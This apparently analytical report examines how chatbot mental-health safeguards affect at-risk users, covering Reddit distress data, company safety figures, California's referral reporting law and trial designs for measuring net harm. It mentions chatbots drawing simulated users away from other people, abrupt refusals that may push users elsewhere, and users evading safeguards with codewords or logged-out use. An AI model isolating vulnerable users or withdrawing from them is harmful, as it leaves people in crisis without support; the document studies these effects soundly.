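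For 19 of these events, the researchers had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyse. They collected 7,096,739 posts and comments from forums devoted to the affected products, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. Software classified each one as expressing suicidal thoughts, anxiety, loneliness or other distress. The researchers then modelled the daily share of each kind of expression in roughly this way:

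*log-odds of distress = usual level + existing trend + changes on comparison forums + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards*

The comparison forums, which cover films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help control for events that affect Reddit as a whole. The researchers attribute only the jump to the disruption.

The odds of suicidal expression rose by an average of 11.5% (0.109 on the log-odds scale). The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%, so it includes no change. The odds of anxiety rose by 10.1% and those of stress by 5.8%, and both intervals exclude zero.

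When a change removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship, the rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger than after other changes, with an interval from 10% to 91%. The researchers counted the removal of GPT-4o as such a change, but not an update that had made the same model excessively flattering, because users could still talk to it. Anxiety, depression and stress declined faster after these changes than after others, but the researchers found no similar decline for suicidal expression.

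#### What the Reddit data measure

Do and colleagues measured the language of whole communities, which can change even if no individual feels worse. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a day, and 20 of them express suicidal thoughts. If contented members who wrote 100 of the other posts leave, the forum has the same 20 posts among 900. The odds that a post expresses suicidal thoughts have risen by 11%, almost exactly the average increase that the researchers found.

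Forum posts may instead understate former members' distress if the people who suffer most stop posting. Software could also mistake mourning for suicidal expression, because people who have lost a companion often describe the loss as a death.

The 11.5% figure does not isolate the effect of safeguards either, because the model pools 30 events with different causes. Fifteen had safety or regulatory reasons, 11 were commercial and 5 came from product development, with one counted twice. Even the safety and regulatory group includes Character.AI's removal of characters over copyright claims. The researchers also generally required evidence of a negative reaction to include an event, unless users had lost their companion completely, so a restriction that users quietly accepted would rarely appear.

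#### Bans that leave time to adjust

The risk of cutting users off abruptly can be a reason to introduce a ban carefully rather than abandon it. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed Character.AI's ban for minors but feared that some might harm themselves if they lost a companion too quickly. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she asked California's health department to warn parents to watch their children in the following weeks. She said children might feel as if a best friend had died, and that parents often did not know how attached their children were.

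Character.AI replied that it had consulted experts, reduced teenagers' permitted hours in stages and given them lists of other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the time limits were better than an immediate cutoff, but he wanted a more gradual withdrawal and help for teenagers in reaching clinicians. He blamed the company for creating the dependence and then offering too little support.

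The Reddit data fit the view that support matters. Events without practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep temporary access to an old model, had a 49% larger rise in the odds of lonely language. But with only nineteen events, it is hard to separate the effect of support from other differences between them.

### Refusing a conversation and continuing it safely

The argument that vulnerable users are safer on a mainstream chatbot than where they would go instead applies most strongly when the chatbot ends a conversation about suicide, because a user who cannot continue has a clear reason to go elsewhere. It applies less strongly when the chatbot keeps talking but changes how it responds. The debate often treats both kinds of restriction as the same.

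A chatbot can also withdraw without openly refusing, by giving kind and accurate replies that don't invite the person to keep talking. OLMo-2-32b did this in the test by Judd and colleagues. The 43 therapists and trainees who played the users judged that only 14% of its 829 replies invited the person to keep talking. An invitation was about a sixth as likely after seven messages as after the first. As the conversations went on, the model became more likely to name the risk, and it nearly always expressed empathy.

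The evidence that a chatbot's withdrawal discourages people from seeking help is indirect. Judd and colleagues cite research in which asking people about suicide did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them. They also cite a large review in which prevention programmes that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. Other studies have found that people who feel stigmatised are less willing to disclose illness or continue treatment. These findings make harm from withdrawal plausible, but Judd and colleagues did not follow any real users after a chatbot withdrew.

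Schleider and Morris cite research in which some users describe refusals as dismissive. One reader commented on Freedenthal's essay that he had confided in his wife, who left him, and then in his family, who called the police. When he later tried Gemini, it only referred him to a hotline.

Schleider and Morris propose that a chatbot respond to distress by offering a short, structured exercise that researchers have already tested. In one randomised study on social media, some users received a standard crisis-line message and others an enhanced version with such an exercise. Those who received the enhanced version felt less hopeless afterwards and were more than twice as likely to use the resources offered. Schleider and Morris have an interest in this proposal, since Morris runs Koko, which has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI, and both worked on some of the research they cite.

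Liao and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots can also continue a conversation fairly safely. In one set of conversations with the 13-year-old girl, GPT-5.5 and Claude asked in their first reply whether she was thinking of hurting herself, and both invited her to say more. A chatbot can therefore offer a referral and continue the conversation, which removes one reason for the user to leave.

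GPT-5.5, one of the safest chatbots in the test, still had at least one red flag in 48% of its conversations, and Claude had at least one in 47%, though usually only a few. Many of GPT-5.5's flags were for drawing the simulated person away from other people. The longer a chatbot keeps someone talking, the more chances it has to say something harmful, and the person may put off contacting anyone else.

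### Objections to the safer-venue argument

#### It suits companies

A company that removes restrictions may keep more users and earn more money, so it has reason to overstate the danger of its competitors. The argument could still be right, and the main evidence that companion apps respond worse comes from paediatricians and a government agency, neither of which sells chatbots. But they did not show that loosening ChatGPT's safeguards would help anyone. A company that claims it would help should have to publish evidence of what its own at-risk users do after a restriction.

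#### It could excuse any product

Character.AI could claim to be safer than a small companion site that asks for no proof of age, and that site could claim to be safer than an uncensored one. Each company would then have an excuse as long as a worse service existed.

The third premise prevents some of this abuse because it requires a company to show that removing a particular safeguard would lower its own users' risk. Being better than the worst competitor is not enough. The objection still holds when users really would go somewhere worse, because one company's poor standards then give another a reason to do less. Regulators can weaken that excuse by restricting the worse product too. China's rules, for example, covered several companion services at once, although users could still run models on their own computers.

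#### Some people quit and benefit

The argument that vulnerable users are safer on a mainstream chatbot applies to people who would otherwise move to something worse, and it can leave out those who would stop. One teenager hoped Character.AI's ban would end an addiction, and someone who regains sleep and friends after losing a chatbot has benefited from the restriction.

Quitting a chatbot may help a person who used it instead of sleeping but harm one who used it because nobody else would listen. The net effect depends on how many people are in each group and how much quitting affects them.

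#### Mainstream products reach far more people

In Brewster and colleagues' sample, the median general chatbot had 152 million visits a month and the median companion app 1.8 million. A rare fault in ChatGPT could therefore hurt more people than a common one in a small app.

Suppose 1,000,000 vulnerable people use a mainstream chatbot and 10,000 use a companion app. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second receive a dangerous reply, those replies reach 10,000 people on the mainstream chatbot and 1,000 on the app. Improving the mainstream chatbot would be more urgent.

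But the same difference in size makes substitution more serious, because a company with more users has more people to drive away as well as more harm to prevent. If a restriction sent just 1% of the mainstream chatbot's vulnerable users to the companion app, the number of vulnerable people there would double.

#### Children differ from adults

An adult can weigh the risks of a chatbot and decide to accept them. OpenAI's Sam Altman has described the company's approach as treating "adult users like adults". He also said in 2025 that OpenAI was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with under-18s, even in fiction. The case for restricting children depends partly on which chatbot gives better replies, but also on the possibility that children are less able to judge the advice they receive, and on adults' duty to protect them even when they object.

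The comparison is also less favourable to general chatbots for some children. With the 13-year-old girl who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion chatbots averaged 9.5 red flags per conversation and the general ones 6.2, a much smaller gap than overall. For the 17-year-old boy at the same stage, the figures were 11.6 and 3.0. Character.AI had already barred minors from such chats when the researchers ran the test, so a real 13-year-old could have had these conversations there only on an account that passed as an adult's.

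Still, having a duty to protect children does not mean that turning them away protects them. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of tests with simulated young people, reports that most chatbots offered crisis resources. If ChatGPT refuses to talk to a 15-year-old about suicide, the teenager loses whatever help it might have given, and a parent who does not know about the conversation cannot make up for that loss.

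## What do a company's own figures miss?

A company's figures leave out people who have stopped using its chatbot. The company can recognise danger only in what users write, so someone who hides a plan looks like any other user.

### Users, messages and conversations

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this was 1.2 million people, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding these percentages would count them more than once.

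A weekly figure of 1.2 million people doesn't show how many are affected over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people came back every week, to more than 60 million, if a different group appeared each week.

OpenAI separately reported that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This category is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs and thoughts that fall short of a plan. Dividing one figure by the other would therefore not show how many such messages an at-risk person sends.

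OpenAI warned that all these estimates could change materially as its methods and its users changed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a newer total of more than 900 million weekly users but did not update the share of users at risk. It also mentioned "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls but did not say how many accounts had been linked or how many alerts had been sent.

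For a study of emotional use, Anthropic instead counted conversations, in a random sample of about 4.5 million from Claude.ai in April 2025. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite the finding that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", which covers emotional support, advice and companionship. Someone who talks to Claude about loneliness every night would count many times. Anthropic also left out requests to create content, so a person who writes about their own suicide as a story might not count at all.

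| Figure | Company | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | Weekly users |
| 0.05% with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | OpenAI | Messages |
| 65 to 80% fewer inadequate replies | OpenAI | Replies in real conversations |
| 2.9% "affective" | Anthropic | Conversations |
| 94% appropriate in longer tests about suicide and self-harm | Anthropic | Simulated conversations |
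| Over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Referrals |

### Fewer flags, same danger

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and 1,500 of them are at risk, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate. The company's detector flags 80% of the at-risk users, or 1,200 people. The company then introduces a stricter safeguard. In response, 10% of the at-risk users leave for another chatbot, and some of the others become more careful about what they write, so the detector flags only 60% of the remaining 1,350, or 810 people. The number flagged has fallen by about a third, even though nobody is better off.

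Several other changes would produce the same count.

| What happened | At-risk users on the product | Share detected | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,500 | 80% | 1,200 |
| Some leave and others hide their risk | 1,350 | 60% | 810 |
| Nobody leaves, but more people hide their risk | 1,500 | 54% | 810 |
| The company makes its detector less sensitive | 1,500 | 54% | 810 |
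| About a third leave | 1,013 | 80% | 810 |
| About a third recover | 1,013 | 80% | 810 |

The danger has fallen only in the last row, and the numbers there are the same as in the row above. The company could check whether the people missing from its figures had stopped using their accounts, but someone who has recovered may also stop using a chatbot.

The example leaves out false alarms. OpenAI says its system has to accept some of these to catch a useful share of the real cases. If the detector in the example also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users, it would add about 1,000 flags both before and after the change. Total flags would then fall by 18%, from about 2,200 to 1,800, and a company might attribute that drop to ordinary variation.

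A flagged rate can also fall because a product becomes more popular. If a chatbot had 1 million users, 1,500 of them at risk, and gained 500,000 more who were not at risk, the share at risk would drop from 0.15% to 0.10% even though the number at risk stayed the same. ChatGPT gained roughly 100 million weekly users between OpenAI's two posts, so even a new rate from the same method would be hard to compare with the old one.

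For the same reasons, a rise in flags can be good news. The detector may have started to catch people it used to miss, users may trust the chatbot enough to say more, or some may have returned from a worse chatbot. OpenAI's safety summaries could increase the number of flagged conversations even if no more people were in danger. If a regulator treated every rise as a failure, a company could improve its record by making its detector less sensitive.

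### When monitoring makes people say less

Monitoring can lead users to hide things from a chatbot, and how much they hide probably depends on what happens after a message is flagged. Only the user sees a helpline banner, but a notice to a parent or a referral to the police lets other people decide what happens next, so a user who fears the outcome has more reason to keep quiet. An adult who chose a contact through OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature has less reason to hide things than a teenager whose parent insisted on linking accounts.

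The companion users who adopted codewords changed what they wrote because of a safeguard, but they did so to keep a certain kind of reply. Someone who wants to avoid an alert might behave differently.

Fear of other people's reactions may also lead people to use chatbots. Many US adolescents who seek mental health advice from chatbots keep it secret. If they learn that a chatbot may contact a parent, some may stop confiding in it, while others may be relieved that an adult finally knows. Their secrecy alone cannot show which reaction is more common.

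The users who hide their suicidal thoughts may be the ones in most danger. Suppose that 1,000 users have suicidal thoughts that the detector would recognise, and 100 of them are close to acting. If alerts lead half of those 100 and 10% of the other 900 to conceal their thoughts, the number of flags falls by only 14%, but the detector misses half of the users who most need help. Morrin's observation that the highest-risk patients sometimes say least makes this pattern plausible, although it concerns patients in general, not people who know that software is reading their messages.

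Morrin also warns that users may disengage if safety measures interrupt too often or feel intrusive. They might close their accounts, or they might keep using the chatbot for homework and recipes and take everything else elsewhere. In the second case, the company would still see an active user but would no longer see any sign of risk.

#### Danger that takes up few messages

Even people who conceal nothing may write about suicide only rarely. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages from users and chatbots. A language model scored how well each message fitted each of 28 descriptions, using the three previous messages as context, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

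The 69 user messages confirmed to express suicidal thoughts made up less than 0.02% of all messages. Even if users wrote only half of the messages, the share of user messages would be about 0.035%, lower than OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for ChatGPT as a whole. One of the 19 people died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable. Moore and colleagues set a high threshold for messages about harm, so they will have missed some. They also selected people who showed signs of delusions, not people with suicidal thoughts, and delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. Still, a person in serious danger can send thousands of messages about physics or religion and only a handful about dying. A company that tracked the share of messages about dying could easily overlook such a person, which is a reason to prefer figures for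 users.

### Better scores and better conversations

OpenAI claims that its October 2025 model gave 65 to 80% fewer inadequate replies in real conversations than the August version of GPT-5. The announcement gives only this relative change. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If 1.2 million people each received one reply, about 84,000 would still get an inadequate one in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

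A chatbot's failure rate in real conversations can also fall because different people are using it. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations with at-risk users. It gives a bad final reply in 40% of the 200 long and difficult ones and in 5% of the other 800. That makes 120 bad replies, or 12%. If half of the people in the difficult conversations leave, there are 80 bad replies in 900 conversations, or 8.9%. The failure rate has fallen by about a quarter without any change to the model.

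Departures alone probably don't explain OpenAI's result. Clinicians also compared replies from the new model and GPT-4o in difficult conversations, and found that the new model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies, depending on the topic. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but the model itself seems to have improved.

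#### Tests built from old mistakes

OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 challenging conversations for each topic. The third column below is calculated from the scores in the second.

| Topic | Test score, August and October 2025 | Fall in test failures | Fall in inadequate replies to real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
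| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% |

On two of the three topics, the model improved considerably more on the tests than with real users. In its system card for the October model, a document about the model's safety tests, OpenAI says it built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, which may explain the difference.

Suppose an old model fails in 100 out of 1,000 kinds of conversation, and a new model fails in a different 100. A company that builds its test from the old model's failures will see the score rise from 0 to 100%, although users are no better off. Real cases are rarely this extreme, and fixing known failures is worth doing. But such a test is much better at finding the old model's weaknesses than the new one's.

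Training can widen the gap. Morrin describes fixed sets of test prompts as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. If developers train a model on the prompts or close copies, it may learn to answer them well without getting better at responding to the many other ways people express distress.

#### The 2026 results

Newer figures have the same limits, and the companies acknowledge some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's current flagship, performed at least as well as its predecessor in every category of safety test. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, because the test cases are deliberately hard. It also ran its main tests without system-layer safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour, so these scores are not evidence that parental alerts or account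 bans protect anyone. OpenAI did test Astra with teen protections in place for users under 18, but again on difficult cases that do not show how often problems occur.

For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI added a test closer to everyday use. It took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the results. The conversations are real, but the users were responding to an older model, so the test doesn't show what they would have written after GPT-5.5's reply or whether they would have stayed.

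Anthropic's results show how much a score depends on the kind of test. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model responded acceptably to 99.3% of single risky messages about suicide and self-harm. It behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 percentage points) of longer simulated conversations on the same subject. That figure rose to 94% when the model received the instructions that Claude is given on Claude.ai.

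The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% in longer conversations without those instructions, so Fable 5.1 looks much worse at 60%. Part of the difference may come from the test, since Anthropic updates its evaluations and says older models' scores shift when it does. But the newer models may also be worse in some respects. Anthropic reported regressions in how Mythos 5, released in June 2026, responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and it relied largely on new instructions for Claude.ai to correct them.

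The higher figure applies only to people who stay on Claude.ai. For someone who moves to a wrapper app that runs on the same model, the rate may be closer to the 60%, unless the app's operator adds good instructions. This gap seems to conflict with Transluce's finding that consumer apps were not generally safer than APIs. However, the two results came from different tests, and Transluce's conclusion covered several companies, so both could be correct.

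In late 2025, Anthropic also tested its models on real conversations. It took chats about mental health struggles that users had shared through a feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The test is demanding because the model has to recover from an earlier model's poor replies. However, it includes only people who chose to send feedback, so it probably misses those who closed the app in disgust or kept the worst to themselves.

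### California's count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year, from 1 July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the preceding calendar year. The first reports should therefore cover 2026. Operators must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from them.

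The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer service bots, some voice assistants and some video game characters. The definition could cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as Character.AI, although their operators may dispute that.

These reports will give outsiders something to check. A large platform that reported only a handful of referrals would have trouble claiming that its detector works. A sharp change in referrals from one year to the next would need explaining if the operator had not changed its detector or its rules for showing referrals. If referrals fell on one platform after a ban and rose on its rivals, users may have moved, though yearly totals could not prove it.

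Comparisons between companies will be much weaker. The law requires a count of referrals, so one person who sees a helpline notice 20 times adds as much to the total as 20 people who each see it once. The detector's setting also affects the total. In the earlier example of fiction about suicide, the more sensitive setting nearly tripled the number of flags. Operators must measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal pointed out. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular audits by independent third parties, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final law does not.

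Operators also have a legal reason to refer users when in doubt. Failing to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts could be a violation, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. Extra referrals may help some people, but they would raise the referral count even if no more users were in danger.

The law limits the reports to referral counts and protocols, and bars personal information about users. This protects privacy, but it also means the reports will not include how many people used the chatbot, how many contacted the helpline or what happened to them. Someone who stops using companion chatbots and calls a friend will drop out of the totals, as will someone who moves to a model on their own computer, and the reports will not distinguish between them.

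## How can the net effect on harm be measured?

*Net harm* covers everyone a safeguard affected, including those who evaded it, moved to another chatbot or stopped using chatbots. A company's own figures don't cover all of these people. Calculating net harm is simple in principle, but nobody has measured most of the necessary quantities.

### Adding up the harm

In this model, the at-risk users of one chatbot would suffer a total harm of 1 without the safeguard. Once the safeguard starts, a share *d* of them (the diversion share) move to another chatbot because of it. A share *q* stop using chatbots, and a share *v* stay but evade the safeguard. For the rest, who stay and don't evade it, the safeguard reduces harm by a fraction *e*.

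People who evade the safeguard keep their old rate of harm. For those who move, the old rate is multiplied by *r*, the *relative hazard*, which is the rate of harm in the new venue divided by the rate in the original one before the safeguard. For those who stop, it is multiplied by *s*. Adding up the four groups gives:

*net harm = (1 − d − q − v)(1 − e) + v + d·r + q·s*

The table uses invented values: e = 0.6, d = 0.10, q = 0.05, v = 0.15, r = 2 and s = 1.

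| Group | Share of at-risk users | Harm compared with before | Contribution to net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and get the protection | 70% | 0.4 times | 0.28 |
| Stay but evade it | 15% | The same | 0.15 |
| Move to another chatbot | 10% | Twice as much | 0.20 |
| Stop using chatbots | 5% | The same | 0.05 |
| Everyone | 100% | | 0.68 |

Net harm falls by 32%. Harm on the original chatbot falls by 57%, to 0.43, because the people who moved or stopped no longer use it. A company that also misses harm among those who evade the safeguard counts only 0.28, a fall of 72%.

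The safeguard still reduces harm somewhat in this example, but it would not if the other chatbot were dangerous enough. The three groups who do not move contribute 0.48, so the safeguard has no net effect on harm when the 10% who move contribute the remaining 0.52, which happens at r = 5.2.

The next table varies the share who move and the relative hazard, and keeps the other values the same.

| Share who move | Net harm if r = 1 | Net harm if r = 2 | Net harm if r = 5 | Break-even r |
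|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2 |

If 30% of users move to a chatbot that is only twice as risky, their move cancels the whole benefit. Moving reduces the benefit even at r = 1, because the person loses the 60% reduction they would have had by staying.

Net harm also depends on the other values in the original example. It would rise to 0.78 if the harm to people who stop using chatbots tripled, and fall to 0.63 if that harm disappeared. Doubling the share who evade the safeguard would raise net harm to 0.77.

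The formula also assumes that people in all four groups were equally at risk to begin with. If the 10% who move would have suffered 25% of the original harm, net harm is 0.90, and the safeguard reduces harm by only 10%. Researchers therefore need to know the initial risk of the people who move, as well as their number.

Real values for *d* and *r* are missing. Diversion varies widely across restrictions outside AI. Researchers have counted red flags in simulated crisis conversations, but those counts do not measure rates of harm.

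### Randomised and staggered trials

The most direct way to measure net harm would be to give a safeguard to a random half of a chatbot's at-risk users and follow both halves, even if they leave the chatbot. No published trial appears to have done this with a system-layer safeguard on a chatbot.

The closest study is a 2019 trial on Koko, a peer-support network where people post about their problems and other users reply. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the service, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock. Classifiers and human moderators later identified 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, and all 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. In one version, an automated assistant then asked how likely they were to use the list and offered doubtful users short answers to common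 worries, such as the fear that a helpline would call the police.

In a follow-up survey, typically about 11 hours later, 48.9% of the people who got the extra step said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. But only 41.3% of the 1,580 people replied, and those at high risk seemed slightly less likely to reply. If nobody who didn't reply had used a service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%. The trial measured whether people sought help, but not whether they came to less harm or what they did on other platforms. Morris co-founded Koko.

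Of the people who doubted that they would use a crisis service, 53% said they just wanted to chat. If a chatbot only refers these people to a helpline, they have a reason to switch to another chatbot.

Koko's researchers could limit their comparison to people the system had flagged, because the two versions were identical until someone was flagged. A trial of parental alerts could not do this, because teenagers who know about the alerts may write less openly, so the flagged teenagers in the two groups would not be comparable. Researchers would have to compare everyone they had randomised, or identify at-risk users from messages written before the trial.

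Second accounts could also distort the result. A teenager assigned to the version with alerts might open a new account and end up in the comparison group. If the company counted accounts instead of people, it would count any harm to that teenager against the version without alerts, and the alerts would look better than they were.

A trial on one chatbot would also miss what its users do on others. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 28.8% of 354 people who used AI for emotional support said they used more than one platform.

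In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the safeguard, but different groups start at different times. If the order is random, researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. A company could introduce parental alerts in one region each month and compare regions that have them with regions still waiting. Word of mouth would distort the results less than if individuals were randomised, since teenagers in the same school would mostly have the same version. But the company may update its model halfway through, and once every region has the safeguard, no comparison group remains for studying long-term effects.

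Suicide prevention researchers have planned staggered trials of this kind. One example is the protocol for a stepped-wedge, cluster randomized controlled trial of the LifeSpan programme in four Australian communities. The trial was designed to compare suicide attempts before and after the programme began, using the rest of New South Wales to check for wider trends.

Other studies of safeguards in real use have had no comparison group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a mental health chatbot for up to a year. Depression and anxiety fell substantially within ten weeks, and clinicians confirmed that the automated safeguards had escalated cases appropriately. But people often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. The study also cannot separate the safeguards' effect from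 the chatbot's. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) evaluates the safeguards of Ash, another mental health chatbot, on 20,000 real conversations. This can show how well the safeguards recognise risk in conversations with Ash, but not what happens to users who leave.

### Following people from one chatbot to another

When a company restricts all users at once, researchers can still compare the periods before and after the restriction. Do and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Reddit data, but those data describe whole communities, so researchers cannot estimate *d*, *q* or *v* from them.

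Counting arrivals at another service can also mislead. In one case in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, activity on Voat began rising before the Reddit ban.

Matching individuals across platforms gives better evidence. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) is a dataset that, for some bans, uses matching usernames to pair people's Reddit posts from before the ban with their Voat posts from after it. For those bans, it includes only people found on both sites, so it can show how their behaviour changed but not what share of users moved. Private chatbot conversations have no public usernames to match.

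#### Browsing panels

A browsing panel is a group of people or households who let a research company record the websites they visit. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used such data to study an expansion of ChatGPT, comparing 945 households that had used ChatGPT only while logged out with 429 that had used Gemini. The researchers had no login records, so they distinguished logged-in from anonymous use by the web addresses that ChatGPT contacted. The same technique might detect a teenager who logs out to avoid a parental alert.

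Panels can also show which sites people use together. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) examined which sites people visited in the minutes before and after using ChatGPT. Character.AI was among the sites with unusually high use at those times, compared with similar households that never used ChatGPT. This shows only that use overlaps, but repeating the comparison before and after a restriction could help measure diversion.

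The main weakness is the small sample. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, 945 users would include one or two people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A panel would need to recruit at-risk people deliberately, and those who agree to have their browsing recorded may have less to hide than those who refuse. Household data may also confuse a parent's browsing with a child's.

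#### Donated conversations

People can give researchers their own chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. This method does not require the company to agree to the study. Volunteers who use several chatbots could request their data from each, and researchers could then see whether a conversation that ended with a crisis message on one chatbot continued on another.

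Few people are willing to share their chat histories. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 1,131 Character.AI users completed a survey, but only 237 also submitted their chats, despite the offer of an extra $20. The researchers used a statistical model of who donates to correct for differences between donors and non-donors. Such corrections depend on assumptions about why people refuse, and someone who wrote about suicide may refuse because of what the chats contain.

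Collections of cases chosen because harm occurred can reveal how harm develops, but they also can't be used to calculate a rate of harm without knowing how many similar users came to no harm. This limitation applies to the logs that Moore and colleagues studied and to the 185 reports, gathered by a support group, that clinicians at King's College London coded for *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026).

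#### Follow-up surveys

Surveys can ask restricted users whether they moved elsewhere, stopped or found a way around the safeguard. Researchers already know how to recruit at-risk users. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health problems. It surveyed each person only once. A study of safeguards would need to survey people again after a restriction, and ask the same questions of similar people who had not faced one.

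Forum posts probably exaggerate how many people move openly to another chatbot, but surveys sent by the original company could understate it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 restricted users move. If 20% of them answer the survey and 50% of the others do, only 20 of the 470 replies come from people who moved. The diversion share would appear to be about 4% instead of 10%.

To estimate *s*, researchers could pay a random group of users to stop using chatbots for a month. Existing trials mostly test the effect of starting to use a companion for a study, which is quite different from losing one after a year. For example, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days.

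### Health records and deaths

Health records can capture harm wherever a person turns after a chatbot safeguard stops them. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) used health records to track self-harm among 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts at four US health systems. Researchers randomly assigned them to usual care, either alone or with one of two extra programmes delivered mainly through online messages. Hospital records and state death records then showed who had harmed themselves over 18 months, without relying on survey responses.

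A chatbot company would find this harder, because it may have only an email address and a false birthdate. Researchers could instead start with patients and ask for permission to link their chatbot histories to their medical records. Either way, hospital records miss self-harm that never led to treatment.

Deaths are the least ambiguous outcome, but they are so rare that a trial would need a huge number of people. Suppose 200 of every 100,000 high-risk people die by suicide each year, and a safeguard would reduce this to 160. The starting rate of 200 is plausible, since 45 of the 18,644 outpatients whom the researchers could follow died over 18 months, or about 160 per 100,000 a year.

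To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group in a trial needs *n* people:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ is 0.002 and p₂ is 0.0016, so each group needs about 176,000 high-risk people. About 350 people in the first group and 280 in the second would die within a year. If the safeguard reduced deaths by 10% instead of 20%, each group would need about 744,000 people.

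OpenAI might have enough users for the smaller trial, since its estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week, but most other companies would not.

Even a 10% reduction may be too much to expect, because people die by suicide for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. Suppose a tenth of the deaths in this group would not have happened without a chatbot's influence. A safeguard that cut those deaths by 32%, the net reduction in the worked example, would lower the total by 3.2%, from 200 to 193.6 per 100,000. A trial would need about 7.5 million high-risk people in each group to detect that difference. A trial that found no difference in deaths would therefore be weak evidence that a safeguard had failed.

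Trials in whole regions face the same problem. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* describes a plan for a staggered trial with suicide deaths as its main outcome. According to the plan, the trial needed at least 184 deaths a year to detect a 20% fall, which was feasible because the province had 365 in 2017.

### Outcomes that are easier to detect

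Researchers can run a smaller trial if they measure an outcome more common than death. The figures below come from plans for trials of other kinds of help. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* uses a score for suicidal thoughts, and *Evaluation of the SPIRIT Integrated Suicide Prevention Programme* measures the share of Indian pupils who have such thoughts. *A randomized controlled multicenter trial of post-suicide attempt case management* counts repeated suicidal behaviour among Japanese patients. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* is the plan for the US outpatient trial.

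| Outcome | Change the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Score for suicidal thoughts | 0.3 standard deviations | 285 |
| Any suicidal thoughts | From 19% to 15% | 1,433, or about 2,280 when whole schools are randomised |
| Repeated suicidal behaviour after an attempt | From 15% to 10.5% a year | 421 |
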